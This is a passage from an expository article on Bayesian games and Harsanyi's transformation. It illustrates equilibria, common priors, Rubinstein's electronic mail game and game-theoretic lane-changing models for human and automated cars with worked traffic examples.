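The game has two more equilibria. In one, the first driver always goes and the second always yields. Neither driver can gain by changing his rule. The second driver would get −1 from going and gets 0 from yielding, however much of a hurry he is in. The first driver gets *t* from going, which is at least as good as the 0 he would get from yielding. In the other equilibrium, the roles are reversed.

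These three are the only equilibria, apart from differences in what an indifferent driver does. All three satisfy Harsanyi's definition with the same hidden types and the same prior. The transformation makes the game solvable but does not determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach.

*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a game with no hidden payoffs. Two players start at opposite ends of a two-row grid. They can advance only along the upper row, but either can pull over into the lower one. Each player loses 100 points in a collision, gains 30 for arriving, and loses 1 for every step on the way. In one equilibrium, the first player always advances and the second pulls over when they come face to face. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium, and because the game is symmetric,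 there is no way to predict which will occur. In the experiments, most human players followed neither pattern.

The symmetric equilibrium at the narrow gap is also fragile. If one driver uses a cutoff of *x*, the other's best cutoff is (1 − *x*) ÷ *x*, or 1 if that figure is above 1. Suppose the second driver is slightly too cautious and uses 0.65 instead of 0.618. The first driver's best reply is 0.54, the second driver's reply to that is 0.86, and the first driver's next reply is 0.17. The second driver then always yields and the first always goes, which is one of the unequal equilibria.

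*Chicken*, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, has the same structure. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) finds that its two unequal equilibria are stable and its symmetric one is unstable. Yet *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that a common test from evolutionary biology picks out the symmetric equilibrium. The results differ because the first analysis follows two particular players, who can drift into different roles, while the evolutionary test applies to a single population whose members cannot tell which role they are in. The outcome at a narrow gap may therefore depend on whether the drivers can tell their roles apart.

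### Priority rules and reputations

A priority rule lets the drivers know which equilibrium to expect. Suppose the rule is that the driver with the parked cars on his side gives way. Both drivers can see which of them that is, and if each expects the other to follow the rule, neither gains by breaking it. The rule therefore needs no police to enforce it in this game.

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) defines giving way as not continuing if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) uses the order of arrival to make one car the leader and the other the follower. The follower prepares for the worst the leader might do, and the leader, knowing this, can drive more assertively.

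At the narrow gap, a priority rule gives the two drivers a much higher combined payoff than the symmetric equilibrium. The driver with priority gets 0.5 on average and the other gets 0, whereas the symmetric equilibrium gives them a total of only 0.09. The rule still often lets the less hurried driver go first. If the driver with the higher *t* always went first, the total would average 2/3, but neither driver can see the other's *t*.

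Even a driver with priority should go only if the chance that the other driver goes too is below *t* ÷ (1 + *t*), which is 1/3 when *t* = 0.5 and 1/11 when *t* = 0.1. At the Tottori roundabout, few people seemed to know who had priority, so drivers had little reason to be confident that the other would yield.

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example with higher stakes, in which an automated car approaches a family about to cross the road. The car does best in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed and the family waits. But if the family steps out, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so even a small chance of this makes the equilibrium unattractive. A more cautious outcome would protect both sides with little loss of payoff, but it is not a Nash equilibrium.

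Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that a rule also fails when the other driver follows a different one. They cite reports of automated cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in car parks. They explain that cars with identical strategies make identical choices in a symmetric situation, when one needs to go and the other to wait. In the narrow-gap game, two drivers with the same cutoff can still act differently because their values of *t* may differ, but identical cars on equally urgent trips would have the same *t*. Qi and colleagues propose a strategy in which either car can go first, depending on how the two move during the encounter.

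Without a rule, a reputation can have the same effect. In an exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, Albert and Bill play chicken, and each may be normal or reckless. A normal player gets 100 if he drives on and the other swerves, 85 if he swerves, and 0 if neither swerves and he is injured. A reckless player gets 100, 0 and 50 in the same three cases, so he never swerves.

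Suppose everyone knows that Albert is normal and that Bill is reckless with probability *r*. Albert should drive on only if the chance that Bill swerves is above 85 per cent. If *r* is above 0.15, the chance cannot be that high, so Albert swerves. A normal Bill expects this and drives on, as a reckless Bill would. This is the only equilibrium, even if Bill is probably normal. If *r* is below 0.15, there is also an equilibrium in which Albert drives on and a normal Bill swerves.

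Hidden types can also leave a single equilibrium when neither player has a special reputation. *Static games of incomplete information* (Polborn, 2024) describes a game in which two players each receive 1 if at least one of them contributes to a shared benefit. Each player has a private cost of contributing, drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The method used at the narrow gap gives a cutoff of 2/3, so each player contributes if their cost is below 2/3, which happens with probability 1/3. Neither player contributes in 4/9 of cases.

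Here, half of all players have a cost above 1 and never contribute, so a player with a low cost does better to contribute himself than to rely on the other player. The players' replies to each other also converge, because if one raises his cutoff by 0.01, the other lowers his by only 0.005. At the narrow gap, the other driver lowers his by about 0.026 in response to the same increase.

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) proves a general result of this kind for conflicts between countries that can act as hawks or doves. In games like chicken, the equilibrium is unique if the types are independent and spread widely enough. Each player must then have some chance of being a type whose best action does not depend on what the other player does. Fear of meeting a committed hawk makes the weaker types back down, which encourages the tougher types to act as hawks,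 and this continues until every type's action is determined. At the narrow gap, this process never starts because no driver is willing to go if the other is certain to go.

Correlation between types makes the game more likely to have several equilibria. If both drivers tend to be in a hurry at the same time of day, a very hurried driver expects the other to be very hurried too and cannot count on him to back down. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a large, publicly known difference in hostility can select an equilibrium in which the more hostile player usually gets his way, as Bill does.

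Harsanyi treated the choice between equilibria as a problem of its own, and his biography in *Harsanyi, John Charles* lists it separately from his work on incomplete information. In *The tracing procedure* (Harsanyi, 1974), he used Bayesian ideas to define a solution for non-cooperative games in general.

### Private motives instead of coin tosses

Hidden types also help to explain equilibria in which players seem to act at random. Suppose that *t* is 0.5 for both drivers at the narrow gap, and both know it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/3. Going is then worth 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 = 0, the same as yielding. This is called a mixed equilibrium. It is puzzling because drivers do not seem to choose at random at narrow gaps, and an indifferent driver has no reason to go exactly a third of the time.

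In 1973 Harsanyi proposed an explanation, now known as the purification theorem. Real payoffs vary a little from person to person in ways that others cannot see. If each driver's *t* comes from a small range around 0.5, almost every driver has one action that is strictly better for him, and nobody has to randomise. The other driver still sees someone who sometimes goes and sometimes yields. The cutoff calculation gives these results:

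| Range of *t* | Cutoff | Chance that a driver goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.531 | 0.347 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.503 | 0.335 |
| Exactly 0.5 | none (random choice) | 0.333 |

As the range shrinks, the odds that a driver goes approach those of the mixed equilibrium, even though no driver randomises. Harsanyi proved that, for almost all finite games, suitable small, independent private differences can reproduce any equilibrium in this way. The equilibria in which one driver always goes also remain under these differences, so purification does not select an outcome either.

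Harsanyi's theorem works less reliably for games played over time. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) extend the idea by adding independent private differences to the payoffs at every point where such a game can end. They use it to study what a player should infer from a move that has probability zero in equilibrium. A merging driver faces this problem when the driver behind does something that no type of driver would do in equilibrium.

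## Must all drivers start from the same probabilities?

Every calculation so far has used a single prior that both drivers accept. Game theorists call this the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine. The drivers can still disagree at the ramp under this assumption, but only because they have different private information. In the earlier two-by-two table, a hurried merging driver puts the chance of meeting a courteous driver at 1/2 and a relaxed merging driver puts it at 2/3, but both figures follow from the same four probabilities in the table.

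### A test for two types on each side

Suppose a modeller knows the beliefs of all four types of driver and wants to find out whether any prior could have produced them. The following numbers are illustrative:

- Hurried and relaxed merging drivers both put "aggressive" at 0.5.
- An aggressive following driver puts "hurried" at 0.8, and a courteous one puts it at 0.3.

If a common prior exists, each belief fixes the ratio between two neighbouring cells of its table. For example, an aggressive following driver thinks "hurried" four times as likely as "relaxed", so the hurried-and-aggressive cell must be four times as large as the relaxed-and-aggressive one. The modeller can start at one cell, go round all four and multiply the ratios along the way:

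| Step | Whose belief fixes the ratio | New cell ÷ old cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried, courteous → hurried, aggressive | Hurried merging driver | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Hurried, aggressive → relaxed, aggressive | Aggressive following driver | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4 |
| Relaxed, aggressive → relaxed, courteous | Relaxed merging driver | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Relaxed, courteous → hurried, courteous | Courteous following driver | 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 |

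The last step leads back to the first cell, so under a common prior the product of the ratios must be 1. Here it is 3/28, so these beliefs have no common prior.

These beliefs are inconsistent with a common prior. Both types of merging driver give "aggressive" the same probability, so under a common prior the merging driver's hurry would be independent of the following driver's temperament. Both types of following driver would then have to give "hurried" the same probability, but they give it 0.8 and 0.3. Such beliefs are plausible, since people who are always in a rush may well assume that everyone else is too.

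The beliefs in the earlier example pass the test because their ratios, in the same order, are 1, 1, 2 and 1/2, which multiply to 1. The modeller can also rebuild the prior from these ratios. If the first cell has size 1, the others have sizes 1, 1 and 2, and dividing by the total of 5 gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, as in the table.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, state the general condition, which they credit to Harsanyi and a later extension by Rodrigues-Neto. If every type assigns a positive probability to every opposing type, a finite set of types has a common prior exactly when every route from one cell to another gives the same product.

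This requirement is demanding. With two types on each side, the drivers hold four beliefs, but a table whose cells sum to 1 has only three free numbers, so any three of the beliefs determine the fourth. With three types on each side, the beliefs must satisfy four separate conditions. In general, *k*₁ types of merging driver and *k*₂ types of following driver produce (*k*₁ − 1)(*k*₂ − 1) conditions. The problem did not arise in the original merge game because its merging driver had only one type.

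Hellman and Samet prove that, when each player has several types, the beliefs that fit a common prior are a vanishingly small part of all possible beliefs. But people do not pick their beliefs at random, so whether a common prior is plausible depends on where the beliefs came from. Two drivers who watched the same traffic, for example, might have formed beliefs that fit together well.

### Harsanyi's preference for a common prior

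In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi examines whether a suitable prior exists. He proves that if a prior fits the players' beliefs, it is essentially unique. In the two-by-two case, the ratios fix the relative sizes of the cells, and the requirement that the cells sum to 1 then fixes their exact values.

The word "essentially" allows for games that split into parts whose players never meet. Suppose only lorries use the slip road at night and only cars use it by day. Each driver then has beliefs only about drivers of the same kind of vehicle, and these beliefs do not determine what share of merges happens at night. A prior with 10 per cent of merges at night fits them as well as one with 30 per cent, and the difference does not affect what any driver should do.

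Harsanyi calls a game consistent if it has a common prior. He recommends using a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to. This fits his view that the prior describes the social process that brings the players together. If the players are estimating the frequencies of one process, their estimates should differ only because they have seen different things, and what a player has seen can be part of his type.

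Some drivers' beliefs seem inconsistent with a common prior only because the modeller has defined the types too narrowly. Harsanyi calls these inconsistencies spurious. Suppose one merging driver has commuted on a motorway for ten years and another is visiting from a country where people rarely give way. They will disagree about how many following drivers are courteous. A modeller can add "commuter" and "visitor" to the list of types and look for a prior over the longer list, but may not find one, because adding types also adds conditions that the prior must satisfy.

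If the disagreement remains, Harsanyi can still use Selten's version of the game, with a separate player for each type. The equilibrium condition makes sense there because it depends only on what each player believes after learning his own type.

The beliefs that failed the test can serve as an example. Suppose a courteous following driver always yields. An aggressive one gets 0 from yielding, 1 from holding his speed if the other car waits, and −1 from holding if it merges, so he holds only if he thinks the chance of a merge is below 1/2. A hurried merging driver is late for a flight and loses 8 by waiting, so he always merges. Aggressive drivers think the merging driver is hurried with probability 0.8, so they yield. A relaxed merging driver can work this out, so he merges too. In the only equilibrium, every merging driver merges and every following driver yields.

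If aggressive drivers, like courteous ones, assign a probability of 0.3 to the merging driver being hurried, the beliefs have a common prior. There is still an equilibrium in which hurried and relaxed drivers all merge and courteous and aggressive drivers all yield, but there is now also one in which relaxed drivers wait and aggressive drivers hold their speed. So a common prior isn't necessary for an equilibrium to exist, and it doesn't guarantee that there is only one.

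Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that equilibria exist without a common prior in a wide class of games. Their main condition is that there is a set of independent probabilities such that no player assigns positive probability to an event that has probability zero under that set. Any game with finitely many types meets this condition.

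Without a common prior, the drivers' beliefs in the example do not determine how often a hurried merging driver meets an aggressive following driver. A modeller can still work out what each type does, but has to supply these frequencies separately to calculate average delays or the number of near misses.

### Can strangers have a common prior?

Aumann defended the assumption of a common prior in 1987. He argued that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational grounds for assigning different probabilities, so any difference between rational people must come from a difference in information. Two strangers at a ramp have had different information for as long as either has known anything about other people. A common starting point would have to come before all of that, so a driver's type would have to include everything he has learned in his life. Aumann's argument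 may support a common prior over types that detailed, but it gives little reason to expect one in a model where drivers are simply courteous or aggressive.

The economist Stephen Morris surveyed the debate in 1995 and rejected the claim that rationality requires a common prior. A person can use Bayes' rule to revise his probabilities, but not to choose the ones he starts with. On this view, two rational people can have different starting probabilities, just as they can have different tastes. The objection has some force for drivers, because someone driving abroad for the first time must start with a guess about the local drivers, and a single encounter gives him little chance to correct it.

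Gul objected that the assumption may not even have a clear meaning. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, explain his objection by comparing a card game with a game of incomplete information. Card players all know the same things at an earlier stage, before the deal. A game of incomplete information has no such stage, and Gul called it "meaningless" to talk about one.

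Bonanno and Nehring accept that this stage is fictitious, but they show that a common prior between two people can be restated in terms of what they believe now. Roughly, it means that there is nothing about which the two commonly know that their expectations differ. Bonanno and Nehring extend the mathematics to larger groups, but they are unsure whether the extra condition this requires has a natural meaning.

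Bonanno and Nehring apply the idea to an example of Gul's. One person knows whether it is raining, and the other puts the chance of rain at either 0.4 or 0.5. The first person thinks the two figures equally likely, and all of this is common knowledge. Going round the four cells gives a product of 2/3, so there is no common prior. The two people do not openly disagree about the probability of any event, but Bonanno and Nehring construct a quantity whose expected value is 0.11 for one person and 0.12 for the other, whatever their types, and both know this.

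Strangers can satisfy this condition without having shared a prior stage. But the condition applies only to disagreements that are common knowledge, and two people who noticed each other a few seconds ago have little common knowledge about each other's beliefs. A small table of types gives them far more common knowledge than that, because it assumes that everyone knows what each type believes.

#### A bet that both drivers would accept

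Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, express the same idea in terms of money. With finitely many types, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that every type of every player expects to profit from.

The beliefs with the product 3/28 allow such a bet. If the pair turns out to be hurried and courteous, or relaxed and aggressive, the following driver pays the merging driver 15. Otherwise the merging driver pays 10. The four types expect to gain these amounts:

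| Type | Expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| Hurried or relaxed merging driver | 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 |
| Courteous following driver | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Aggressive following driver | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 |

Each driver expects to gain, even though the bet only moves money from one to the other. A bookmaker could charge each driver 2 for arranging the bet and make 4 from every pair without risk.

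In *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, Nau (1992) uses this kind of reasoning to justify the common prior assumption. He supposes that players reveal their probabilities and preferences by accepting gambles. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that a rational person's bets should never add up to a certain loss, and Nau applies the same standard to a group. If the group's beliefs do not fit a common prior, an outsider can make a certain profit from its members. Nau's argument leads to a broader solution than Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' actions to be correlated.

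The betting argument applies poorly to driving. Drivers do not bet on each other's temperaments, and if they did, nobody could settle the bets, because a driver's type usually stays hidden after the encounter. Two drivers with inconsistent beliefs therefore lose no money to a bookmaker and have no reason to make their beliefs consistent.

#### What drivers can learn from past encounters

Two drivers may meet only once, but each has met thousands of others, and perhaps that experience would eventually give them the same prior. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine examined this possibility in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (2004). Players who see enough after each game to learn how common each type is end up with a common prior. Players who see less than that usually can't learn how each type behaves either, so it takes quite restrictive assumptions for them to learn one another's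 strategies while still disagreeing about how common each type is.

This is a problem for both sides of the debate. Anyone who drops the common prior but keeps equilibrium has to explain how drivers came to predict each other's behaviour so well. But drivers see only whether cars slow down or keep going, not the types of the people driving them. A driver may learn that six in ten cars yield at a gap of a certain size without learning why. If he never merges in front of a close car, he may not learn even that much, because he never sees how its driver would react. Experience could therefore give regular users of one road similar expectations about behaviour while leaving them with different ideas about motives.

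### Types built from beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi starts with a list of types written by the modeller. In 1985, Mertens and Zamir showed how to construct types from the players' beliefs alone. Their construction also explains why a short list can be enough for some situations but not others.

Mertens and Zamir's construction begins with the uncertain facts, such as the drivers' payoffs. As in Harsanyi's regress, each player has a first-order belief about these facts, a second-order belief about both the facts and the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. The levels must be consistent, so if a driver's second-order belief implies a 60 per cent chance that the other driver is courteous, his first-order belief must also put that chance at 60 per cent. They proved that a complete sequence of this kind determines a probability distribution over the facts and the other players' complete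 sequences, so the sequence can serve as a type in Harsanyi's sense. The set of all such sequences, called the universal type space, includes every possible pattern of belief, even those with no common prior.

A model with two types per driver uses a tiny part of this space. The earlier table, for example, leaves out an aggressive driver who thinks everyone is in a hurry. It also leaves out a following driver who wonders whether the other driver has seen him, or who suspects his large black car makes him look more aggressive than he is. If each temperament could go with any of three beliefs, each driver would have six types and the table would have 36 cells instead of four.

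Using the whole universal space is not a practical alternative. It is infinite, and Kojevnikov and Song cite a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when the players' types come from this space. They also warn that two models with the same beliefs at every level can have different equilibria, depending on how the modeller writes down the types.

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows how much difference extra types can make. In his example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. The owner believes it is worth 1 with probability 2/3, while a possible buyer puts that probability at 1/3. Each knows the other's belief, and both would gladly trade at 1.5. No single prior can produce these beliefs if they are common knowledge.

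Lipman replaces each of the two states with many equally likely copies. The owner's private information narrows the possibilities to a group of three, with two copies of "worth 1" and one of "worth 2". The buyer's information leaves a group with one copy of "worth 1" and two of "worth 2". Both people then hold their original beliefs, but they now share a common prior and differ because of their information. The "worth 1" copies eventually run out as the owner's groups are formed, so beliefs in the last group are different. With enough copies, that group can be as many steps of reasoning away as needed.

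He proves that this works for any finite model and any finite number of levels, as long as the players agree about what is possible. So the product of 3/28 rules out a common prior only for the four types in the table. A model with many more types could have a common prior and still reproduce the drivers' beliefs to ten levels or a hundred. No finite set of questions about what drivers think other drivers think could distinguish the two models. If the remote levels of belief never affected behaviour, a modeller could ignore the difference.

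### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which they do affect behaviour. Two players each choose A or B. In the usual state, which has probability 3/4 in this version, they want to choose A together. In the rare state, they want to choose B together. Each gets 2 if they succeed. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 3, and every other result is worth 0.

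Only player 1 can see the state. If it is the rare one, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. His computer sends a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

Suppose player 1 chooses A in the usual state. If player 2 has received nothing, he is almost certain that the state is the usual one, so he also chooses A.

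Now suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost (50.25 per cent), because a reply could have been sent only if the message arrived. If the message was lost, player 2 will choose A. Player 1 can therefore expect at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 = −0.51 from choosing B. Choosing A gives her 0, so she chooses A even though she knows the state is the rare one.

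Player 2 is in the same position if his computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more. His confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than the next message, and if it was lost, player 1 will choose A. So player 2 chooses A too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

In the rare state, the computers send an average of 100 messages before one gets lost. The players then know the state, know that they both know it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still choose A and get nothing. If the state were common knowledge, with infinitely many such levels, they could both choose B and get 2 each.

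Rubinstein himself doubted that a real player who saw the number 17 on the screen would still choose A. But the game shows that equilibrium analysis can be sensitive to levels of belief that a small model leaves out.

High-order beliefs cannot matter in the original merge game, because the following driver's action depends only on his temperament. They can matter when each driver's best action depends on what the other will do and a driver does badly if he is the only one who goes. Two drivers who flash their headlights at each other at a narrow gap may be in this position, since neither can be sure the other saw the last flash.

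### One driver's decision and a model of both drivers

The statistician Joseph Kadane and the public-policy scholar Patrick Larkey argued that a player who follows Harsanyi's Bayesian hypothesis needs no equilibrium theory, because he can form his own probabilities about what the other player will do and choose the best action. Harsanyi replied that if a player expects a rational opponent, his probabilities should reflect what a rational opponent would do. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) call the resulting dispute a "schism" between subjective probability theory and game theory.

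For a single merge, Kadane and Larkey's approach is often enough. With the original payoffs, the merging driver should merge if he thinks the chance the other driver will hold his speed is below 1/3. Suppose he has watched 100 similar encounters and the following driver held his speed in 25 of them. Merging is worth 3 − 9 × 0.25 = 0.75, so he should merge. He does not need to know how many drivers are courteous, what the other driver believes about him, or whether their beliefs come from a common prior.

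This approach becomes less reliable if many merging drivers change their behaviour at once. Suppose the aggressive following drivers of the later example have learned that most merging drivers wait. They hold their speed, and someone who counts how often they do so will conclude that merging is risky. But if they came to expect more than half of merging drivers to merge, they would yield. This cannot be learned from the old counts, because they were made when most merging drivers waited. Predicting the new behaviour requires a model of both drivers, in which each driver's expectations about the other match what the other does.

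Such a model does not need a common prior, as the inconsistent example showed. Most modellers assume one anyway, because they can then derive every type's beliefs, and how often each pair of types meets, from a single table. Nau later proposed a less exact alternative, in which the solution of a game is typically a set of probability distributions, partly because players may have different priors. A modeller who estimates one prior from traffic data has described the drivers on that road, but must separately assume that the drivers themselves believe that prior.

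## How have traffic researchers applied the transformation to lane changing?

In 2015, Alireza Talebpour, Hani Mahmassani and Samer Hamdar published an early and influential lane-changing model built on Harsanyi's transformation, in *Modeling lane-changing behavior in a connected environment*. In the model, Nature draws the reason for the lane change, and drivers' temperament is left out. A connected environment is traffic in which vehicles send each other radio messages, for example about their speed or next manoeuvre, and the model represents how these messages change what drivers know about each other.

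### Forced and optional lane changes

Traffic researchers call a lane change mandatory if the driver has to leave his lane, because it ends or because his exit is near. They call it discretionary if he only hopes to go faster in the next lane. The following driver in the target lane often can't tell which kind he is facing, since both begin with an indicator and a car drifting towards the line. But a driver who is about to miss his exit is more likely to push in.

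In the 2015 model, Nature makes the lane change mandatory or discretionary and shows the result only to the driver who is changing lanes. If the cars are connected, the following driver also learns the result from a message, and the game has complete information from the start. The transformation is therefore needed only for cars that cannot communicate. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) cites the 2015 model as one that covers both kinds of lane change. It also describes the usual actions in such models, where one driver merges or stays in his lane and the other gives way or does not.

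This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of a message. Suppose 30 in 100 lane changes on a stretch of motorway are mandatory. A driver who must change lanes does so whatever the following driver does, while one who only wants to change lanes waits until he sees the following car slow down. The following driver gets a payoff of 0 if he slows down. If he holds his speed, he gets 1 if the other car stays out of his lane and −1 if it enters.

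| Following driver's rule | Mandatory (30%) | Discretionary (70%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always slow down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always hold speed | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Slow down only if told "mandatory" | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Without messages, the following driver's best rule is to hold his speed, and someone cuts in on him in 30 encounters out of 100. With messages he gains another 0.3 on average, assuming the messages are true. A driver who only wants to go faster would gain by claiming that his lane was ending, so a message the driver types in would be worth less than one the car sends automatically from its map.

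The purpose of a lane change is sometimes obvious. On the slip road of the running example, both drivers can see that the lane ends, so the following driver knows that the merge is mandatory. He may still not know how much the merging driver minds waiting, and the merging driver does not know whether the following driver is courteous. A model whose only hidden variable is the purpose of the lane change includes neither of these uncertainties.

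### Checking the model against recorded traffic

Talebpour and his co-authors calibrated a simplified version of their model by adjusting its parameters until its lane changes resembled those recorded in NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US government collection of vehicle paths. Its most widely used recordings come from cameras above two Californian motorways in 2005 and give each vehicle's position ten times a second.

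*Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) claims that its model is more realistic than a basic gap-acceptance model, in which a driver changes lanes when the gap is longer than some minimum and the driver behind the gap makes no decision. A game model could be more realistic simply because it lets the following driver react. Testing whether hiding the purpose makes the model more realistic would require comparing two versions of the same game that differ only in whether the following driver knows the purpose.

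In *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour* (2019), Yasir Ali, Zuduo Zheng, Mazharul Haque and Meng Wang criticised earlier game models for leaving payoffs unspecified and for large prediction errors. They also objected to the NGSIM recordings, which cannot test a model's predictions about connected traffic because none of the recorded cars were exchanging messages. They therefore had people drive in a simulator, both with and without information from a simulated communication system, and reported that their model predicted these drivers' choices better than earlier game models did.

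Their model covers only mandatory lane changes, so the variable that Nature draws in the 2015 model has only one possible value here and creates no uncertainty. Any remaining types would have to describe the drivers themselves, for example by how much risk each will accept.

*A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* adds the history of the two drivers' earlier decisions, which a model of a single encounter leaves out. A merging driver often tries several times, and how the other driver responded to the last attempt can affect the next one. The model predicted about 86 per cent of choices correctly, and in simulation it reproduced motorway merging better than a version in which the drivers play only once.

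A score like 86 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often drivers took each action. If drivers waited in 80 per cent of the recorded moments, a model that always predicted "wait" would score 80 per cent without any game theory. A model can also predict actions well while being wrong about motives. If following drivers hold their speed in a quarter of cases, it could be because a quarter of them always hold or because each of them holds a quarter of the time.

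### When the message does not arrive

In *Combined game theory and driving style hybrid traffic flow lane change decision model*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the transformation to traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars. They assume that all the vehicles can exchange messages but that the connection sometimes fails. As in the 2015 model, Nature draws the purpose of the lane change, which is discretionary with probability *k* and mandatory with probability 1 − *k*. The car changing lanes observes the draw, while the following car in the target lane observes only what the first car does.

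The car changing lanes can wait or move over. The following car can accelerate, slow down, keep its speed or move over a lane. If the following car moves over, it starts a new game with the car behind it in its new lane, and so on until there are no more lanes. Guo and colleagues use a program called Gambit to look for a Nash equilibrium.

The following driver does not know the purpose of the lane change because the connection has failed, but Nature does not draw whether a message arrives. This could matter if the connection can fail without the sender noticing, because the driver changing lanes then knows his purpose but not whether the following driver has heard about it. The following driver then has three types, according to whether he has received "mandatory", "discretionary" or nothing. Suppose that one message in ten is lost, regardless of its content. In the earlier example, a following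 driver who receives nothing still puts "mandatory" at 0.3 and holds his speed. Averaged over received and lost messages, the following driver's payoff is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, slightly below the 0.7 he would get with a perfect connection.

### Does the transformation eliminate uncertainty?

In the example, the following driver gets 0.7 when he receives a message over a working radio link, but solving the transformed game gives him only 0.4 when he has no message. The transformation therefore does not eliminate the effect of unreliable communication, contrary to what Guo and colleagues write.

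The mistake comes from shortening a technical phrase. Guo and colleagues correctly describe the transformed game as one of complete but imperfect information, since the following driver has not seen the outcome of the lottery. A few lines later they call it simply a game of complete information. They then base their simulation on a two-car game with complete information because, they say, the transformation always produces one, whether or not the connection is working. Their game leaves out the dashed line around the following driver's decision points, which showed that he did not know the lottery's outcome.

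The vocabulary of game theory makes it easy to leave out the information set. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the transformed game, and *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* calls the word "Bayesian" merely a hint that the game represents incomplete information. Software that finds Nash equilibria will solve whatever game it receives, so the modeller has to make sure that the game still includes the information set.

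The experiment reported by Guo and colleagues also gives a rough idea of which part of their model did the work. They simulated a 3-kilometre, four-lane motorway carrying between 1,000 and 4,500 vehicles an hour, half of them automated, and compared four ways of deciding when to change lanes:

- Each car maximises its own benefit.
- One car moves first and the other responds.
- The cars play the new game, with the same standard payoff weights for every driver.
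- The cars play the new game, with weights adjusted for driving style.

The new game with standard weights produced clearly more accidents and traffic jams than either of the older methods, and above 2,500 vehicles an hour it let fewer vehicles through than any of the others. With the adjustment for driving style, there were no accidents or jams. Average travel time was 13 per cent lower than when each car maximised its own benefit, and about 20 per cent more vehicles got through. The improvement therefore came from this adjustment, which is not part of the lottery.

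The adjustment changes the weight a car gives to the gaps around it. Guo and colleagues sort drivers into four styles, from cautious to aggressive, and give each a risk factor. If all four cars involved in a lane change have the same risk factor, the car changing lanes gives a weight of 3/5 to the gaps in front and 2/5 to the gap behind. If the following driver's risk factor is five times as high as everyone else's, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. Giving the gap behind more weight is a sensible precaution, but it assumes the car has already recognised the following driver's style. In a Bayesian game, the car would assign each style a probability and consider how each kind of driver might respond.

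### Driving style in a leader–follower game

When an automated car joins a motorway, the main unknown is usually whether the human driver behind will yield. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, note that researchers often model this with Bayesian games or Stackelberg games. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. A modeller can combine the two by using a Stackelberg game to set the order of moves and a Bayesian game to represent what the players don't know about each other.

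Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HCOMC*, attempt this combination. The game in their system covers discretionary lane changes by cars already on the motorway. The car changing lanes is the leader. The follower can change lanes, accelerate, slow down or keep a constant speed, depending on driving style. They justify the order of moves by arguing that the car in front meets each traffic situation earlier and that the car behind rarely constrains its decisions.

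Moving first can make the other driver's style irrelevant. In one of the earlier examples, an aggressive driver holds his speed only if he expects the other car to wait, so he yields once he sees it moving over. A leader who knows this can merge every time and get a payoff of 3, even if every other driver is aggressive. But in the original merge game, an aggressive driver prefers to hold his speed even against a merging car. The leader's expected payoff is again 3 − 9*p*, where *p* is the share of aggressive drivers, so he needs to know *p*.

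In a leader–follower game, the other driver's style matters to the leader only if it affects how that driver responds to a car that is already moving over. The assumption that the lane changer leads is questionable, because a driver who sees an indicator and closes the gap before the other car starts to move has in effect taken the lead.

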